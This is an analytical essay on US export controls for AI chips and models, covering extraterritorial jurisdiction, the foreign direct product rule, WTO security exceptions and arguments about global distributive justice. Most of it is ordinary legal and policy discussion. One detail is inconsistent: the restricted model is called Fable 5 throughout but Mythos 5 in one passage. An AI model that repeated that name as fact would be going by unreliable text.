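Trade treaties create much firmer duties because they contain specific promises about exports. Benvenisti cites a World Trade Organization panel's ruling that China, by joining the organisation, had accepted limits on its freedom to restrict exports of certain raw materials.

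### "Rationed intelligence" and "silicon borders"

*Rationed Intelligence* (2026), which a law student published on Völkerrechtsblog four days before the June order, argues that the United States has built a worldwide hierarchy with three tiers. The United States and eighteen close allies can buy chips freely, twenty-three states under an arms embargo can buy almost none, and all other countries are in the middle tier. Each country in the middle tier could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s from 2025 to 2027, or twice as many if its government aligned its export controls with American ones. No international body would hear such a country's complaint about its tier.

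These are the tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule, which never took practical effect and is no longer law. The article reports that the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, but still describes the tiers in the present tense.

The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* is more careful about the tiers, noting that the administration had rescinded the rule "for now". However, it claims that the rule required companies to get permission before making leading models available to users in some countries. In fact, its controls on models applied to the weights, not to ordinary use over the internet.

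The complaint about hierarchy still has some force, because the November rule also sorts buyers without the agreement of their governments.

The Cairo Review gives three reasons why such borders may be unjust. One comes from the philosopher Aaron James, who thinks trade should offer fair gains to everyone who takes part. The November rule's exemption for American companies is the clearest problem by this standard, since it puts Malaysian firms at a disadvantage in their own country. Another reason comes from Laura Valentini, who holds that coercive economic systems must be justifiable to the people they coerce. Her argument applies better to rules for foreign data centres than to a simple refusal to sell.

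The last reason extends Beitz's argument to AI by treating it as similar to a natural resource, because modern economies increasingly need it. But needing something doesn't make it a natural resource. People need bread, and bakers still have a claim to be paid for it. The need for AI may justify helping people who can't get it, but that argument is separate from Beitz's.

### Compatriots, incentives and dangerous capabilities

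Defenders of control can reply that a government owes more to its own people. Much of this debate is about the American philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities within a society are just only if they benefit its worst-off members. Beitz and Thomas Pogge argued that this principle should apply worldwide because global trade makes everyone part of one system of cooperation. Brian Barry objected that trade alone doesn't create such a system. He pointed out that people have traded pottery and weapons since prehistoric times without forming one.

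The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) sets out two further reasons for treating compatriots differently. Michael Blake and Thomas Nagel connect strict duties of equality to coercion. A state forces its own citizens to obey its laws and pay its taxes, so it owes them a special justification. David Miller and other nationalists think people have duties to their national community that a purely global principle leaves out.

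These arguments support giving citizens priority, but they do not justify ignoring the interests of foreigners. The argument from coercion also raises a problem for the November rule. If coercing people creates a duty to justify oneself to them, the United States takes on some of that duty when it requires a Brazilian operator to get a licence.

Rawls himself rejected a worldwide version of his principle. He thought that peoples must help societies too poor or disorganised to govern themselves decently, but that once every society can do so, some may remain much richer than others. On this view, a rich country might have to help Malawi run its health service, but it would not owe Malaysia advanced chips. Rawls made an exception for inequalities that stop peoples from negotiating as equals. Anwar Ibrahim's remark that Malaysia had "no other choice" but to accept an American condition suggests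 that unequal access to chips may come close to being such an inequality.

A second reply is that companies won't invent things if others can take them. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane accept this, which is why their institute would compensate owners. But this reply supports Nvidia's right to charge high prices and gives little support to export controls, because a ban on selling to a willing customer reduces Nvidia's income and therefore its incentive to invent.

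The danger of spreading hazardous capabilities is the strongest reply because it concerns foreigners' interests too. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, people in Lagos would be at risk as well as people in Chicago, and many of them would want its developer to keep the weights secret. A government can also loosen an excessive restriction later, but it can't recall weights once they are released. However, this reply applies only to dangerous capabilities, so it doesn't justify denying a Nigerian school a model that is good at explaining fractions.

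In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Stauffacher (2026) proposes that states accept binding limits on extreme risks, such as biological or cyber attacks, for models that are trained with roughly 10^26 to 10^27 operations and are far more capable than earlier ones. In return, poorer countries would get help adapting open models and building shared regional computing centres. They could also use fully open models such as Switzerland's Apertus. Stauffacher borrows this structure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but warns that many developing countries think they never got what that treaty promised.

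They have reason to want the money early. In 1970 rich countries pledged to try to give 0.7 per cent of their national product in aid by the mid-1970s. According to Buchanan, Cole and Keohane, only five small European countries exceeded that target in 2007.

### Cutting off users and refusing to supply

A state can have a duty not to cut off existing users abruptly without having a duty to supply anyone new. Similarly, a surgeon who is free to turn down new patients still has a duty not to leave partway through an operation.

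Existing users have a special claim because they have arranged their work around the service. A hospital may have moved its records, retrained its staff and cancelled the contract with its old supplier. The more it has given up, the more a sudden cut-off harms it, even if no official promised that the service would continue. A country that had never used the model would be no worse off than before if the United States refused to sell it access.

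Stauffacher describes how strikes on data centres in the Gulf during fighting in June 2026 caused outages that spread to banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict. Missiles caused those outages, but a bank that suddenly lost its systems because of export controls would be in much the same position.

Users can claim a reasonable chance to leave. This would normally include advance notice, time to retrieve their data, a way to ask for an exemption, and a longer period for services such as hospitals. Most of this places very little burden on the supplying state, so it fits Benvenisti's duty to accommodate foreigners where doing so imposes no burden. The claim has to end eventually, because governments would allow far fewer first sales if every sale created a permanent duty to supply.

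Users have some responsibility too. Foreign governments have known since June 2026 that an American model can become unavailable in an evening. A government that now runs its whole benefits system on such a model, with no backup, has a weaker complaint if it loses access than it would have had a year earlier.

An emergency can justify acting without notice. If attackers are using a model to break into power stations, ninety days' notice would give them ninety more days to do it. The government should still explain itself soon afterwards and restore access for low-risk users as quickly as it can. Even if the jailbreak was urgent enough to justify the June order, the government owed foreign users an explanation.

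The November rule's 90-day grace period is short for an operator with contracts lasting several years, and much shorter than the year's notice in the American treaty with Nicaragua. But it does give operators some warning.

The duty to existing users mostly protects people who are already fairly well off. The lawyer in Toronto can appeal to it on losing Fable 5, but a clinic in Malawi that has never had a reliable internet connection cannot, because it had no access to lose. The clinic has to rely on the distributive arguments, which give it a much stronger claim to medicines and electricity than to any particular model.

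## Whether a state may control conduct abroad

A government can owe foreigners notice and reasons even when it has full legal power to cut off their access. But it may lack the legal power to regulate a data centre in another country, because a rule about what people do abroad needs a basis that other states recognise.

### Links between a state and conduct abroad

Lawyers usually ask whether the state has a *genuine connection* with the person, property or conduct it wants to regulate. *Extraterritoriality's Empire* (Criddle 2024) takes this test from a 2018 restatement of American foreign relations law, which recognises six kinds of connection. *Limits on the Extraterritoriality of United States Export Control and Sanctions Legislation* (Voetelink 2022) finds much the same kinds in customary law, but says that two are controversial, namely the conduct's effects within the state's territory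 and the nationality of the victim.

| Basis | What connects the state to the conduct | Standard example | How widely states accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | At least an essential part of the conduct happens on the state's soil | Someone shoots across a border, and the state where the victim dies prosecutes | Universally |
| Effects | Conduct abroad has a substantial effect inside the state | Foreign companies fix the price of goods sold there | Mainly in competition law |
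| Nationality | The person or company is one of the state's own | Japan prosecutes a Japanese citizen for a murder abroad | Widely |
| Nationality of the victim | Conduct abroad harms the state's nationals | Terrorists attack a state's tourists | Increasingly for terrorism, less for other crimes |
| Protection of the state | Foreigners abroad threaten its security or another vital interest | Spies steal its secrets, or forgers print its currency | Widely, but with vague limits |
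| Universal jurisdiction | The crime concerns every state | Piracy or torture | Widely, for a short list of crimes |

In the *Lotus* case, France had to find a rule that prohibited Turkey from prosecuting. Voetelink instead puts the burden on the state regulating foreigners abroad, which has to show a recognised basis for doing so.

Governments can stretch territory as a basis for jurisdiction, even though it sounds like the clearest one. The Dutch bank ING paid $619 million in 2012 to settle American claims that it had broken sanctions, and the French bank BNP Paribas settled for $8.97 billion two years later. American officials claimed jurisdiction partly because payments in dollars pass through banks in the United States. Critics object that the money was only passing between two foreign accounts. The same problem could arise with rented computing power if a Chinese customer's data passed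 through a server in Virginia on its way to Malaysia.

Jurisdiction based on nationality has firmer limits. In 1970 the International Court of Justice held that a company has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated, whoever owns its shares. An American company's subsidiary incorporated in Malaysia is therefore Malaysian, although American sanctions often cover foreign companies that Americans own or control.

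Goods have no nationality. Voetelink cites a 1953 case in which the Supreme Court of Hong Kong held that American goods stored in the colony were no longer subject to American jurisdiction, because a different reading of the American regulations would create "an incursion into the sovereign rights of Hong Kong". The court was interpreting an American regulation, so the ruling isn't a general precedent, but its reasoning would fit American chips in a Malaysian warehouse quite well.

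More than one state can have a genuine connection with the same conduct, and customary law doesn't generally require the state with the weaker connection to give way. Malaysia's authority over a data centre therefore doesn't in itself rule out American authority over it.

### How the foreign direct product rule works

American export controls have long applied to American goods resold abroad. They also cover foreign goods if American parts make up enough of their value, typically 10 or 25 per cent. The foreign direct product rule goes further and can cover an item that foreigners made abroad, even if it contains no American parts and never enters the United States. Voetelink (2023), in *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law*, calls this "the thinnest nexus with the US imaginable".

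By 2023 there were nine versions of the rule. They use three tests:

1. **What was made?** Some versions cover only listed items, such as satellite equipment or advanced chips. Others cover almost anything.
2. **With what technology?** The item must be the direct product of certain American technology or software. Alternatively, it must come from a factory where an essential machine is itself such a product. Even testing equipment can count as essential.
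3. **For whom?** The item must be going to a particular country, buyer or use.

If an item meets all three tests, its seller needs an American licence, wherever the seller is.

The original version of the rule, from 1959, covered only sensitive goods that foreigners made with sensitive American technology and wanted to send to certain countries, mostly Cold War opponents. In 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote a version aimed at the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. By August it applied to any transaction in which Huawei was a party, and it could cover basic commercial goods on no control list.

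The October 2022 version for advanced computing is narrower on the first test, because it covers only chips and related items above certain performance levels. The second test hardly limits it. Every factory that could make such chips used some American equipment or software, so the rule covered practically the whole world's supply. This also helped the United States commercially, because it stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and South Korea's Samsung from taking American chip companies' Chinese customers. Without that protection, the American companies would have complained much more loudly.

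### The Seagate drives

Seagate makes hard drives. Its parent company is incorporated in Ireland, and it has operations in California and factories in Asia. It exported production machines to Singapore, which was lawful, and used them to make drives that it sold to Huawei. The three tests applied as follows:

1. The drives were ordinary commercial goods on no control list. The Huawei version covered them anyway.
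2. The machines were essential to making the drives, and were themselves direct products of controlled American technology.
3. The buyer was Huawei.

Seagate therefore needed a licence, although the drives went from one foreign place to another. In April 2023 it agreed to pay a $300 million penalty for selling Huawei more than 7 million drives without a licence.

The Seagate case shows how far the rule extends, but it's an imperfect test of whether international law allows that reach. Seagate settled, so no court ruled on jurisdiction. The settlement also included the group's Californian company, which the United States could regulate on the basis of nationality. A penalty against a purely Singaporean manufacturer would have tested the legal question much more directly.

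### Whether the rule protects American security

The United States relies on the protective principle, which works well for the narrow versions of its controls. If a foreign factory uses sensitive American technology to make military equipment for an American adversary, the adversary could use that equipment against the United States. Voetelink's 2023 article also accepts the original case against Huawei, because American officials feared that its equipment would let the Chinese government spy on telephone networks, and spying is one of the oldest grounds for using the principle.

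Voetelink concludes that the direct product rules are lawful in principle, but finds the Chinese, Russian and Iranian versions of 2022 and 2023 hard to reconcile with the protective principle. Developing AI is very different from counterfeiting a state's currency, a standard example of conduct the principle covers. But China's policy of *military-civil fusion* aims to pass civilian technology to its armed forces, and Voetelink calls the potential threat from AI "uncharted waters". He thinks the United States should explain much more specifically how each extension of the rule protects its security.

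He had been more sceptical in his 2022 chapter about controls on the resale of American goods. He found that the protective principle couldn't justify most of these controls, because many of the goods were harmless and many of the controls served foreign policy. So the direct product rules are easier to justify under that principle than the resale controls, even though their connection to the United States is weaker. The principle concerns threats, regardless of where the goods came from.

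But then the American machine in the factory does little to justify the rule. It lets American officials put pressure on the factory's owner, who will need spare parts. An equally powerful chip made without American technology would be just as dangerous, and the rule wouldn't cover it. Defenders can say that a state may regulate some threats without regulating all of them, and that Americans have a particular interest in not arming their opponents with American inventions.

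Critics of the broad versions argue that these probably break international law already, or soon will:

1. The protective principle covers only conduct that threatens a state's security or a few other vital interests.
2. The United States keeps a list of goods that it considers sensitive. By its own judgment, a robot vacuum cleaner or an old laptop isn't one of them.
3. The broad versions nevertheless restrict sales of such goods to hundreds of companies, many of them commercial.
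4. No other basis fits, since the sellers are foreign and the sales happen abroad.

Premise 2 is not enough to establish the critics' conclusion, because a harmless object can help a dangerous buyer. For example, an ordinary hard drive is useful in a computer used to design missiles. The critics accept this reasoning when the buyer is a missile manufacturer, but think it becomes implausible as the list of buyers grows.

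Their best example is the *affiliates rule* of 2025, which extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The rule would cover a firm if fifty listed companies each held 1 per cent and a British investor held the other half, even though no listed company controlled it. It wouldn't cover a firm in which one listed company held 49 per cent and thousands of small shareholders held the rest, though the listed company could probably control it.

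The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year as part of its 2025 truce with China over rare earths. Critics take this as evidence that the rule was an economic bargaining chip. The suspension is fair evidence that American officials didn't think the rule indispensable, but it doesn't prove that the security reasons were a pretext. Weapons manufacturers need rare earths too, and governments have often given up one security measure to get another.

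This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the controls on AI chips, which cover listed items that American officials have specifically called dangerous. Those controls are open to doubt because the November rule selects customers by where they are headquartered, not by their military ties.

### Criddle on laws that people never endorsed

Criddle thinks that a genuine connection isn't enough. The argument appeals to self-determination as a rule of law, not only as a moral ideal:

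1. Treaties and customary law give every people a right to self-determination.
2. This includes the right to decide which laws and institutions govern it within its own territory.
3. A foreign state that applies its own law there, without the people's agreement, makes that decision for them.
4. It therefore violates their right, even if it means well and never enforces the law.

He allows two main exceptions. A state may apply its laws to its own nationals abroad, who can take part in making those laws. It may also enforce rules that the foreign people has accepted, by treaty or as customary law. Laws that rest only on effects, the victim's nationality or the protective principle are the most suspect, because the people they bind may never have accepted them.

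Criddle doesn't rely on the ban on intervention, because foreign laws of this kind usually regulate private companies and don't coerce governments. He also doesn't rely on an individual right to democracy, because human rights treaties give people a vote in their own state, not in every state whose decisions affect them.

China's 2020 national security law for Hong Kong shows why a broad protective principle is dangerous. The law applies to foreigners anywhere, and the authorities used it to charge Samuel Chu, an American citizen who ran a campaign group in Washington. Chinese officials could argue that such campaigns threaten their state's security. If Americans use a broad protective principle to justify controls on chips abroad, China could use the same principle to justify charges like these.

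The exception for accepted rules would cover some American controls on AI but not others. Malaysia has joined the Biological Weapons Convention, so an American law against renting computing power to people who design biological weapons would enforce a rule that Malaysia has already accepted. A law to protect America's commercial lead over China would not enforce any rule that Malaysia has accepted.

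Some scholars defend unilateral laws on the ground that such laws can provide things that benefit everyone, such as competitive markets, when states fail to agree on a treaty. Criddle replies that powerful states tend to legislate for others only after failing to persuade them, and that the benefits often go to the powerful states. He thinks these states should instead negotiate, regulate what enters their own territory, and hold other states to their duty to prevent serious harm from spreading across borders.

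The theory is seriously weak as an account of existing law. Criddle says that international lawyers have yet to recognise the limit he proposes, while states have long used the protective principle against foreigners. Suppose someone in Kuala Lumpur pays an Anthropic employee to steal a model's weights. Few governments would deny that the United States may make this a crime, whether or not Malaysians had endorsed the American law. The theory is more convincing as a reason to keep the protective principle narrow than as proof that states have abandoned it.

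### Krisch on regulation as global governance

Krisch (2022), in *Jurisdiction Unbound*, doubts that the traditional categories of jurisdiction still limit states much. The categories look the same, but states have stretched them so far that many can claim authority over the same business. In practice, only a few powerful countries can make companies obey. Krisch therefore thinks it is misleading to treat these disputes as quarrels between equals. In his view, the powerful states are governing world markets, and lawyers should ask whom those states answer to. He wants forms of accountability that protect the self-government of weaker countries as well as the rights of the companies.

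This describes the chip controls well. The United States could give up any claim to jurisdiction over Malaysian data centres and still refuse new chips to any that have Chinese customers, and the operators would behave much as they do now. A legal victory for Malaysia might therefore change little. Krisch suspects that the territorial principle never seriously hindered powerful states.

He also sees a benefit for people in weaker states, who can sometimes use a powerful state's laws against a multinational company that their own government can't control. But he has no ready solution to the imbalance, and thinks existing proposals for easing it have only limited promise. His account explains why Malaysia should want a hearing and an appeal, but is much less help to a judge deciding whether the November rule is lawful.

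### A data centre in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian company rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese firm's local subsidiary, which uses them to train a translation model. Nvidia designed the chips in California and TSMC made them in Taiwan. The cluster has about 15.8 million TPP, which is above the threshold in the November rule.

**Territory** gives the United States little basis for jurisdiction. American officials could have stopped the chips if they left from an American port, but they may have gone directly to Malaysia from elsewhere in Asia. The renting happens entirely in Malaysia.

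**Nationality** doesn't support the American claim either, because neither company is American and chips have no nationality. It would if the operator were incorporated in the United States. American officials have their strongest legal claim over such operators, yet the separate licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia exempts companies with American headquarters.

**Effects** within the United States are a weak basis for American control over this customer's conduct abroad. A good translation model might take business from an American rival, but that is ordinary competition, unlike a cartel's raising prices for American buyers.

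**The protective principle** would give the United States a strong case if the subsidiary were designing missiles for the Chinese army. For a translation model, officials would have to argue that the computing power, or what the firm learns from using it, may reach the army through military-civil fusion. That could be true of a particular firm, but as a general argument it would cover almost anything a large Chinese company buys. The November rule is easier to defend than a ban because officials can approve the translation model, but the operator still needs a foreign government's permission to serve a customer in the operator's own country.

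**Contract** may be a better justification than any of these. Voetelink suggests in a 2022 chapter that allies rarely protest against American resale controls because their companies have agreed to them. Buyers sign forms and contracts that require them to follow American export rules. A Malaysian operator that promised to obey those rules as amended would also have to obey the new one. The European Community rejected this reasoning in the 1982 pipeline dispute, calling such clauses a misuse of the freedom of contract. Voetelink admits that buyers who depend on American suppliers may have no real choice. Second-hand buyers may not have signed any such agreement.

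The type of punishment also matters. Some scholars argue that a state may refuse to do business with a foreign company for almost any reason, because access to its market is a territorial matter, but that it needs a real jurisdictional basis to impose fines or criminal penalties. American officials have long used such refusals. In 1953, they cut off a Dutch trading firm that they accused of diverting antibiotics and insecticides. Voetelink accepts the distinction but notes that losing the American market can hurt a company more than a large fine. It could force a data centre that needs new chips every few years to close.

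Under the usual bases for jurisdiction, the United States may block the next shipment to this operator, unless a treaty says otherwise, but it would struggle to justify fining the operator over the translation model.

### A foreign employee in California

Under the order of June 2026, Anthropic needed a licence before a Canadian engineer working for it in San Francisco on a temporary visa could use Fable 5. A state may make laws for everyone in its territory, so international law lets the United States regulate her use of the model without the fiction of a deemed export. Criddle accepts that states have this power, so his objection to foreign rule doesn't apply to her.

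She complains that the order treated her differently from the American at the next desk. The most relevant treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States ratified in 1992. It guarantees everyone equal protection of the law and prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race, religion, national origin or "other status". In 1989 the United Nations committee that monitors the Covenant heard a complaint from 743 retired Senegalese soldiers who had served in the French army but received smaller pensions than their French comrades. The committee held that nationality counts as "other status" and that France had discriminated, because both groups had earned their pensions by the same service.

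The committee allows different treatment if the criteria are reasonable and objective and the aim is legitimate. Keeping a dangerous model from foreign intelligence services is a legitimate aim, but nationality was a crude criterion. The order restricted a Canadian who might have built the model's safeguards but not a permanent resident from China, and citizens can also sell secrets. The government let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again after two weeks, which suggests that a narrower order was possible from the start. The government could reasonably answer that it needed those two weeks to find out whether a narrower order would work.

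US military export rules can be even cruder. When someone outside the United States gives controlled military data to a foreigner, the rules treat the data as sent to every country where the recipient has ever been a citizen. Sharing it with an engineer in London who gave up Iranian citizenship decades ago could still count as sending it to Iran.

The Canadian engineer would find it hard to use the Covenant. When the United States ratified it, the Senate declared that its main provisions do not by themselves create rights that people can enforce in American courts. The government also stated its understanding that it may treat people differently if doing so is rationally related to a legitimate aim, which is an easy test to pass. The international convention against racial discrimination is even less useful, because it expressly does not cover distinctions between citizens and non-citizens.

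American constitutional law protects foreigners too, but judges defer to the federal government on immigration and security. In *Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that kept most non-citizens out of federal jobs, largely because the agency that wrote it, the Civil Service Commission, had no responsibility for foreign affairs. President Ford then reimposed the restriction by executive order. The Commerce Department is responsible for export controls, so a court would probably be more likely to uphold its rules on them than it was to uphold the Commission's.

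Employment law restrains companies more than it restrains the government. It generally lets an employer treat foreigners differently when a federal rule requires this, but not when the employer merely finds it convenient. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle claims that its export compliance checks had discriminated against non-citizens.

The engineer's moral claim is stronger than her legal one. If a state has a special duty to justify itself to the people it coerces, as Blake and Nagel argue, the United States owes her much of what it owes her American colleagues. She obeys the same laws and pays the same taxes, but she can't vote. Officials may still have had good reasons to exclude her, but the order was based only on her nationality, when it should have been based on the risk she posed.

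### What would settle the dispute

A few courts have ruled on older controls. During the pipeline dispute, Sensor, a Dutch subsidiary of an American company, refused to deliver equipment because of the American rules. A court in The Hague found that nationality didn't appear to justify those rules, and ordered Sensor to honour its contract. A Malaysian court could reason the same way about a data centre. Its ruling would protect the operator in Malaysia, but it couldn't make the United States sell the operator more chips.

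The International Court of Justice would be the obvious place to get a general answer, but the United States withdrew its general consent to the Court's jurisdiction because of the *Nicaragua* case. Nothing suggests that it would consent to a case about chips. The UN General Assembly could request an advisory opinion without American consent. It requested one in 2017 on the Chagos Islands, which Britain had separated from Mauritius before Mauritius became independent. The opinion wasn't binding, but it added to the pressure on Britain, which signed a treaty in 2025 to hand the islands over. On chips, the Assembly could usefully ask whether a state may regulate how goods are used abroad because its technology helped to make them.

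American judges could limit the rule without deciding whether it violates international law. Since 1804 the Supreme Court has preferred to interpret statutes in ways that don't violate international law. The Export Control Reform Act covers items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", so a company could argue that Congress didn't mean to extend that jurisdiction further than international law allows. The company would probably lose, because judges have read the act broadly and are reluctant to question security decisions. The Canadian engineer could more easily get a ruling on discrimination, since she could sue in California if she lost her job because of a similar order.

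A treaty would be clearer than any court judgment, as one was for collisions at sea. The 1997 treaty on terrorist bombings may be the best model. Its roughly 170 parties agreed on how to define the crime, which states may claim jurisdiction over it and how they must help one another. A treaty on computing power could prohibit renting it out for work on certain weapons, leave the licensing of data centres to the country they are in, and entitle the exporting state to information about suspicious customers.

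Without a treaty, state practice could slowly settle the question. The American view would become law only if states such as Malaysia accepted the controls as lawful and the United States accepted China's equivalents. Formal protests and more rulings like the one in The Hague would strengthen the narrower view. The controls on Russia are a partial precedent. The United States exempted more than thirty countries from its direct product rules because they had promised similar controls. Dutch or Japanese officials could then apply their own law to their own companies, and nobody had to decide whether American law applied there.

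## National security as a justification, in law and in morality

Disputes over American AI controls repeatedly return to the claim that the controls protect national security. The protective principle and the main exception in trade law both depend on this claim. It is also a moral argument, because some people would use advanced chips and models to do terrible harm. Governments that make the claim usually want to be the only ones who judge whether it is true.

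### Export licences under trade law

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is the main World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty on goods. Its Article XI forbids members to restrict exports to one another through export licences or any other measure except duties, taxes or charges. Under the GATT, a member may therefore tax its chip exports but not ration them. Article XI makes an exception for temporary bans that relieve critical shortages of food or other essential products, but that doesn't fit controls meant to keep chips from particular buyers.

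The expert panels that judge trade disputes have applied Article XI broadly. In 1988 a panel ruled against Japan for pressing its companies not to export semiconductors below cost, although no Japanese law forbade the sales. The November 2026 rule is a much clearer restriction, since it requires licences that officials can refuse.

Article XI covers only goods, and a lawyer in Toronto who uses Fable 5 is buying a service. The WTO's separate agreement on services mainly governs how members treat foreign suppliers in their own markets, so it gives Canada little help against an American order that stops an American company from serving Canadians. The June 2026 order therefore probably didn't need an exception from WTO rules, but the November rule does.

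### The clauses of the security exception

Article XXI of the GATT lets members depart from its other rules for reasons of security.

| Clause | What a member may do | Use for AI controls |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Keep information secret if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests | Officials could withhold intelligence about a Chinese customer |
| (b)(i) | Take action it considers necessary to protect those interests, relating to nuclear materials | None |
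| (b)(ii) | Take such action relating to trade in arms, or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment | Strong for chips going to an army, weak for chips going to a translation company |
| (b)(iii) | Take such action in time of war "or other emergency in international relations" | Depends on how bad relations with China are |
| (c) | Carry out its duties under the United Nations Charter to maintain peace and security | Covers chips for North Korea, which is under Security Council sanctions, but not chips for China |

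Clause (b)(ii) requires the trade to have the purpose of supplying a military establishment. American officials could argue that China's policy of military-civil fusion makes every large Chinese company an indirect supplier to the army. But a company that buys chips to train a translation model isn't buying them for that purpose, even if the army later finds the model useful.

The main dispute is about the words "which it considers" in clause (b). In the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice contrasted this wording with that of the treaty between the United States and Nicaragua, which excused only measures that were actually necessary. The Court could therefore judge for itself whether the embargo was necessary. The United States argues that the GATT's wording leaves the whole judgment to the government taking the action.

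### Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods

No panel had interpreted Article XXI of the GATT before 2019, as the Jean Monnet Program's *Security Exceptions* (2025) points out. Nicaragua challenged the American embargo under the GATT in the 1980s, but the United States accepted a panel only on condition that the panel not examine the security claim.

The first ruling arose from the conflict that began in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea and fighting broke out in eastern Ukraine. Russia later restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory on the way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Lorries and trains had to detour through Belarus and carry special seals and registration cards, and Russia banned some goods altogether. Ukraine complained to the WTO in 2016, and Russia replied that no panel could review its security claim. The United States supported Russia's legal argument, although it had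 imposed sanctions on Russia over the same conflict.

The panel disagreed with both of them. Its report, the WTO's *Russia* (2019), divides the decisions between the panel and the government:

- **Whether there is a war or emergency.** The panel decides. The clauses limit a government's discretion, and they would be useless if each government could decide for itself whether they applied.
- **What the essential security interests are.** The government decides, but in good faith. It can't relabel an ordinary trade interest as a security interest. In 1975, for example, Sweden limited imports of shoes on the ground that it needed a shoe industry in case of war.
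- **Whether the action protects those interests.** The panel checks only that the connection is plausible.
- **Whether the action is necessary.** The government decides.

The panel defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes do not qualify unless they create military interests or threaten public order. The panel did not require the government to be at war. It noted that the American officials who proposed the clause were thinking of 1939 to 1941, when the United States had not yet entered the Second World War but was already taking security measures.

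Russia won, although it explained itself poorly. It described the emergency as a "hypothetical question", then cited a passage on Crimea and the fighting from one of Ukraine's own trade reports. The panel found this "minimally satisfactory" because the situation was so close to war. A government in a less obvious emergency would have to explain its security interests more specifically.

Ukraine argued that Russia was really punishing it for a trade agreement with the European Union. The panel accepted that the agreement had prompted some of the restrictions, but thought the agreement was closely connected to the wider conflict. *Separating the Political from the Economic* finds the economic motives obvious and questions whether the restrictions were plausible security measures. It also leaves open whether a panel would demand more in a dispute less closely connected to war.

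In 2020, a panel applied the plausibility test against Saudi Arabia under a matching clause in the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. Saudi Arabia had cut relations with Qatar, and the panel accepted that this excused it for preventing a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, but not for failing to prosecute a pirate channel that was copying the broadcaster's programmes.

### The 2022 rulings and the American reply

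In March 2018 the United States put tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, citing national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye complained, and in December 2022 WTO panels ruled for all four. That month another panel ruled for Hong Kong, which had challenged a US requirement that its goods be labelled "China". The United States had introduced the requirement after Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong.

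These panels made it harder to prove an emergency. The panel in the Hong Kong case accepted that the United States and other members were highly concerned about human rights in Hong Kong, but it found no emergency because relations had not reached "breakdown or near-breakdown".

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) rejected the rulings. In USTR's *Statements by the United States at the Meeting of the WTO* (2023), the American ambassador said that the United States would not let WTO panels decide matters of its essential security. She argued that governments have to anticipate threats, and that the panels would make them wait until the damage was done. In her view, a country hurt by another's security measure could still claim compensation for lost trade or withdraw trade benefits in return, but couldn't ask a panel to condemn the measure.

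The complaint about waiting has some force against the Hong Kong ruling, but much less against the 2019 report, which counts latent conflict as an emergency. Compensation is also a poor remedy for a country denied AI chips. Malaysia could raise its tariffs on American soya beans, but that would not supply its data centres with processors.

The American position would also protect China. If China restricted rare earths and cited its security, no panel could ask whether the reason was genuine. Many governments have wanted this freedom for themselves. In the Russian case, according to the WTO report, Brazil, China and Singapore argued that members have wide discretion to define their own security interests. American lawyers would certainly cite those arguments against them in a dispute about chips.

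### China's complaint about the chip controls

On 12 December 2022, China brought a WTO complaint (DS615) against the United States over the chip controls it had introduced that October. China accused the United States of overstretching the idea of national security, as Kanth (2022) reports in *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act*. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists China's claims, which include breaches of the ban on export restrictions and of the duty to treat all members equally.

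A WTO complaint begins with talks, and after 60 days the complaining government can ask for a panel. China has apparently never asked for one. USTR still listed the case as pending in January 2026. The last recorded steps were USTR's replies, in February 2023, to requests from Russia and Taiwan to join the talks. In its letter to Taiwan, USTR again reserved its position that national security is not open to review.

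China has little reason to hurry, because the United States could block a ruling by appealing. A panel's report takes effect only when WTO members adopt it, and they can't adopt it while an appeal is pending. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, which needs three judges to hear a case. The United States has blocked new appointments for years, complaining that the judges exceeded their powers, and since December 2019 there have been too few judges for new appeals. The Appellate Body therefore couldn't hear the American appeals against the 2022 rulings.

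Some WTO members, including China, Brazil, Singapore and the European Union but not the United States, have agreed to use arbitrators in place of the Appellate Body. The EU could therefore get a final ruling on China's export controls, but China can't get one on America's. American companies can't enforce WTO rules in American courts either, because Congress barred private lawsuits based on them when it approved the agreements.

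If a panel did hear the case, the United States would have a good defence for restricting chips bound for the Chinese army, but its other restrictions would be harder to defend. Tension over Taiwan might count as latent conflict, but the United States and China still trade on a huge scale and hold regular talks, which hardly looks like a near-breakdown in relations. To justify the licence requirement for Brazil, the United States wouldn't need to show an emergency in its relations with Brazil, since clause (b)(iii) doesn't specify which countries the emergency must involve. American officials would still have to explain why restricting Brazilian buyers protects the United States from China, and a general reference to "diversion" might not be specific enough.

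### Security controls as bargaining tools

The good-faith test is awkward for the United States because it has bargained over its controls. It suspended the Affiliates Rule for one year as part of the 2025 truce over rare earths. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. The notice's background section gives the dates but doesn't discuss whether the threat has changed.

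Ma (2026) reports in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* that China responded on 9 November by extending its own suspension, also for two months, of tariffs, port fees, export controls on 16 American organisations and measures against 11 other companies. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that China will also keep its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States suspended until 27 January 2027.

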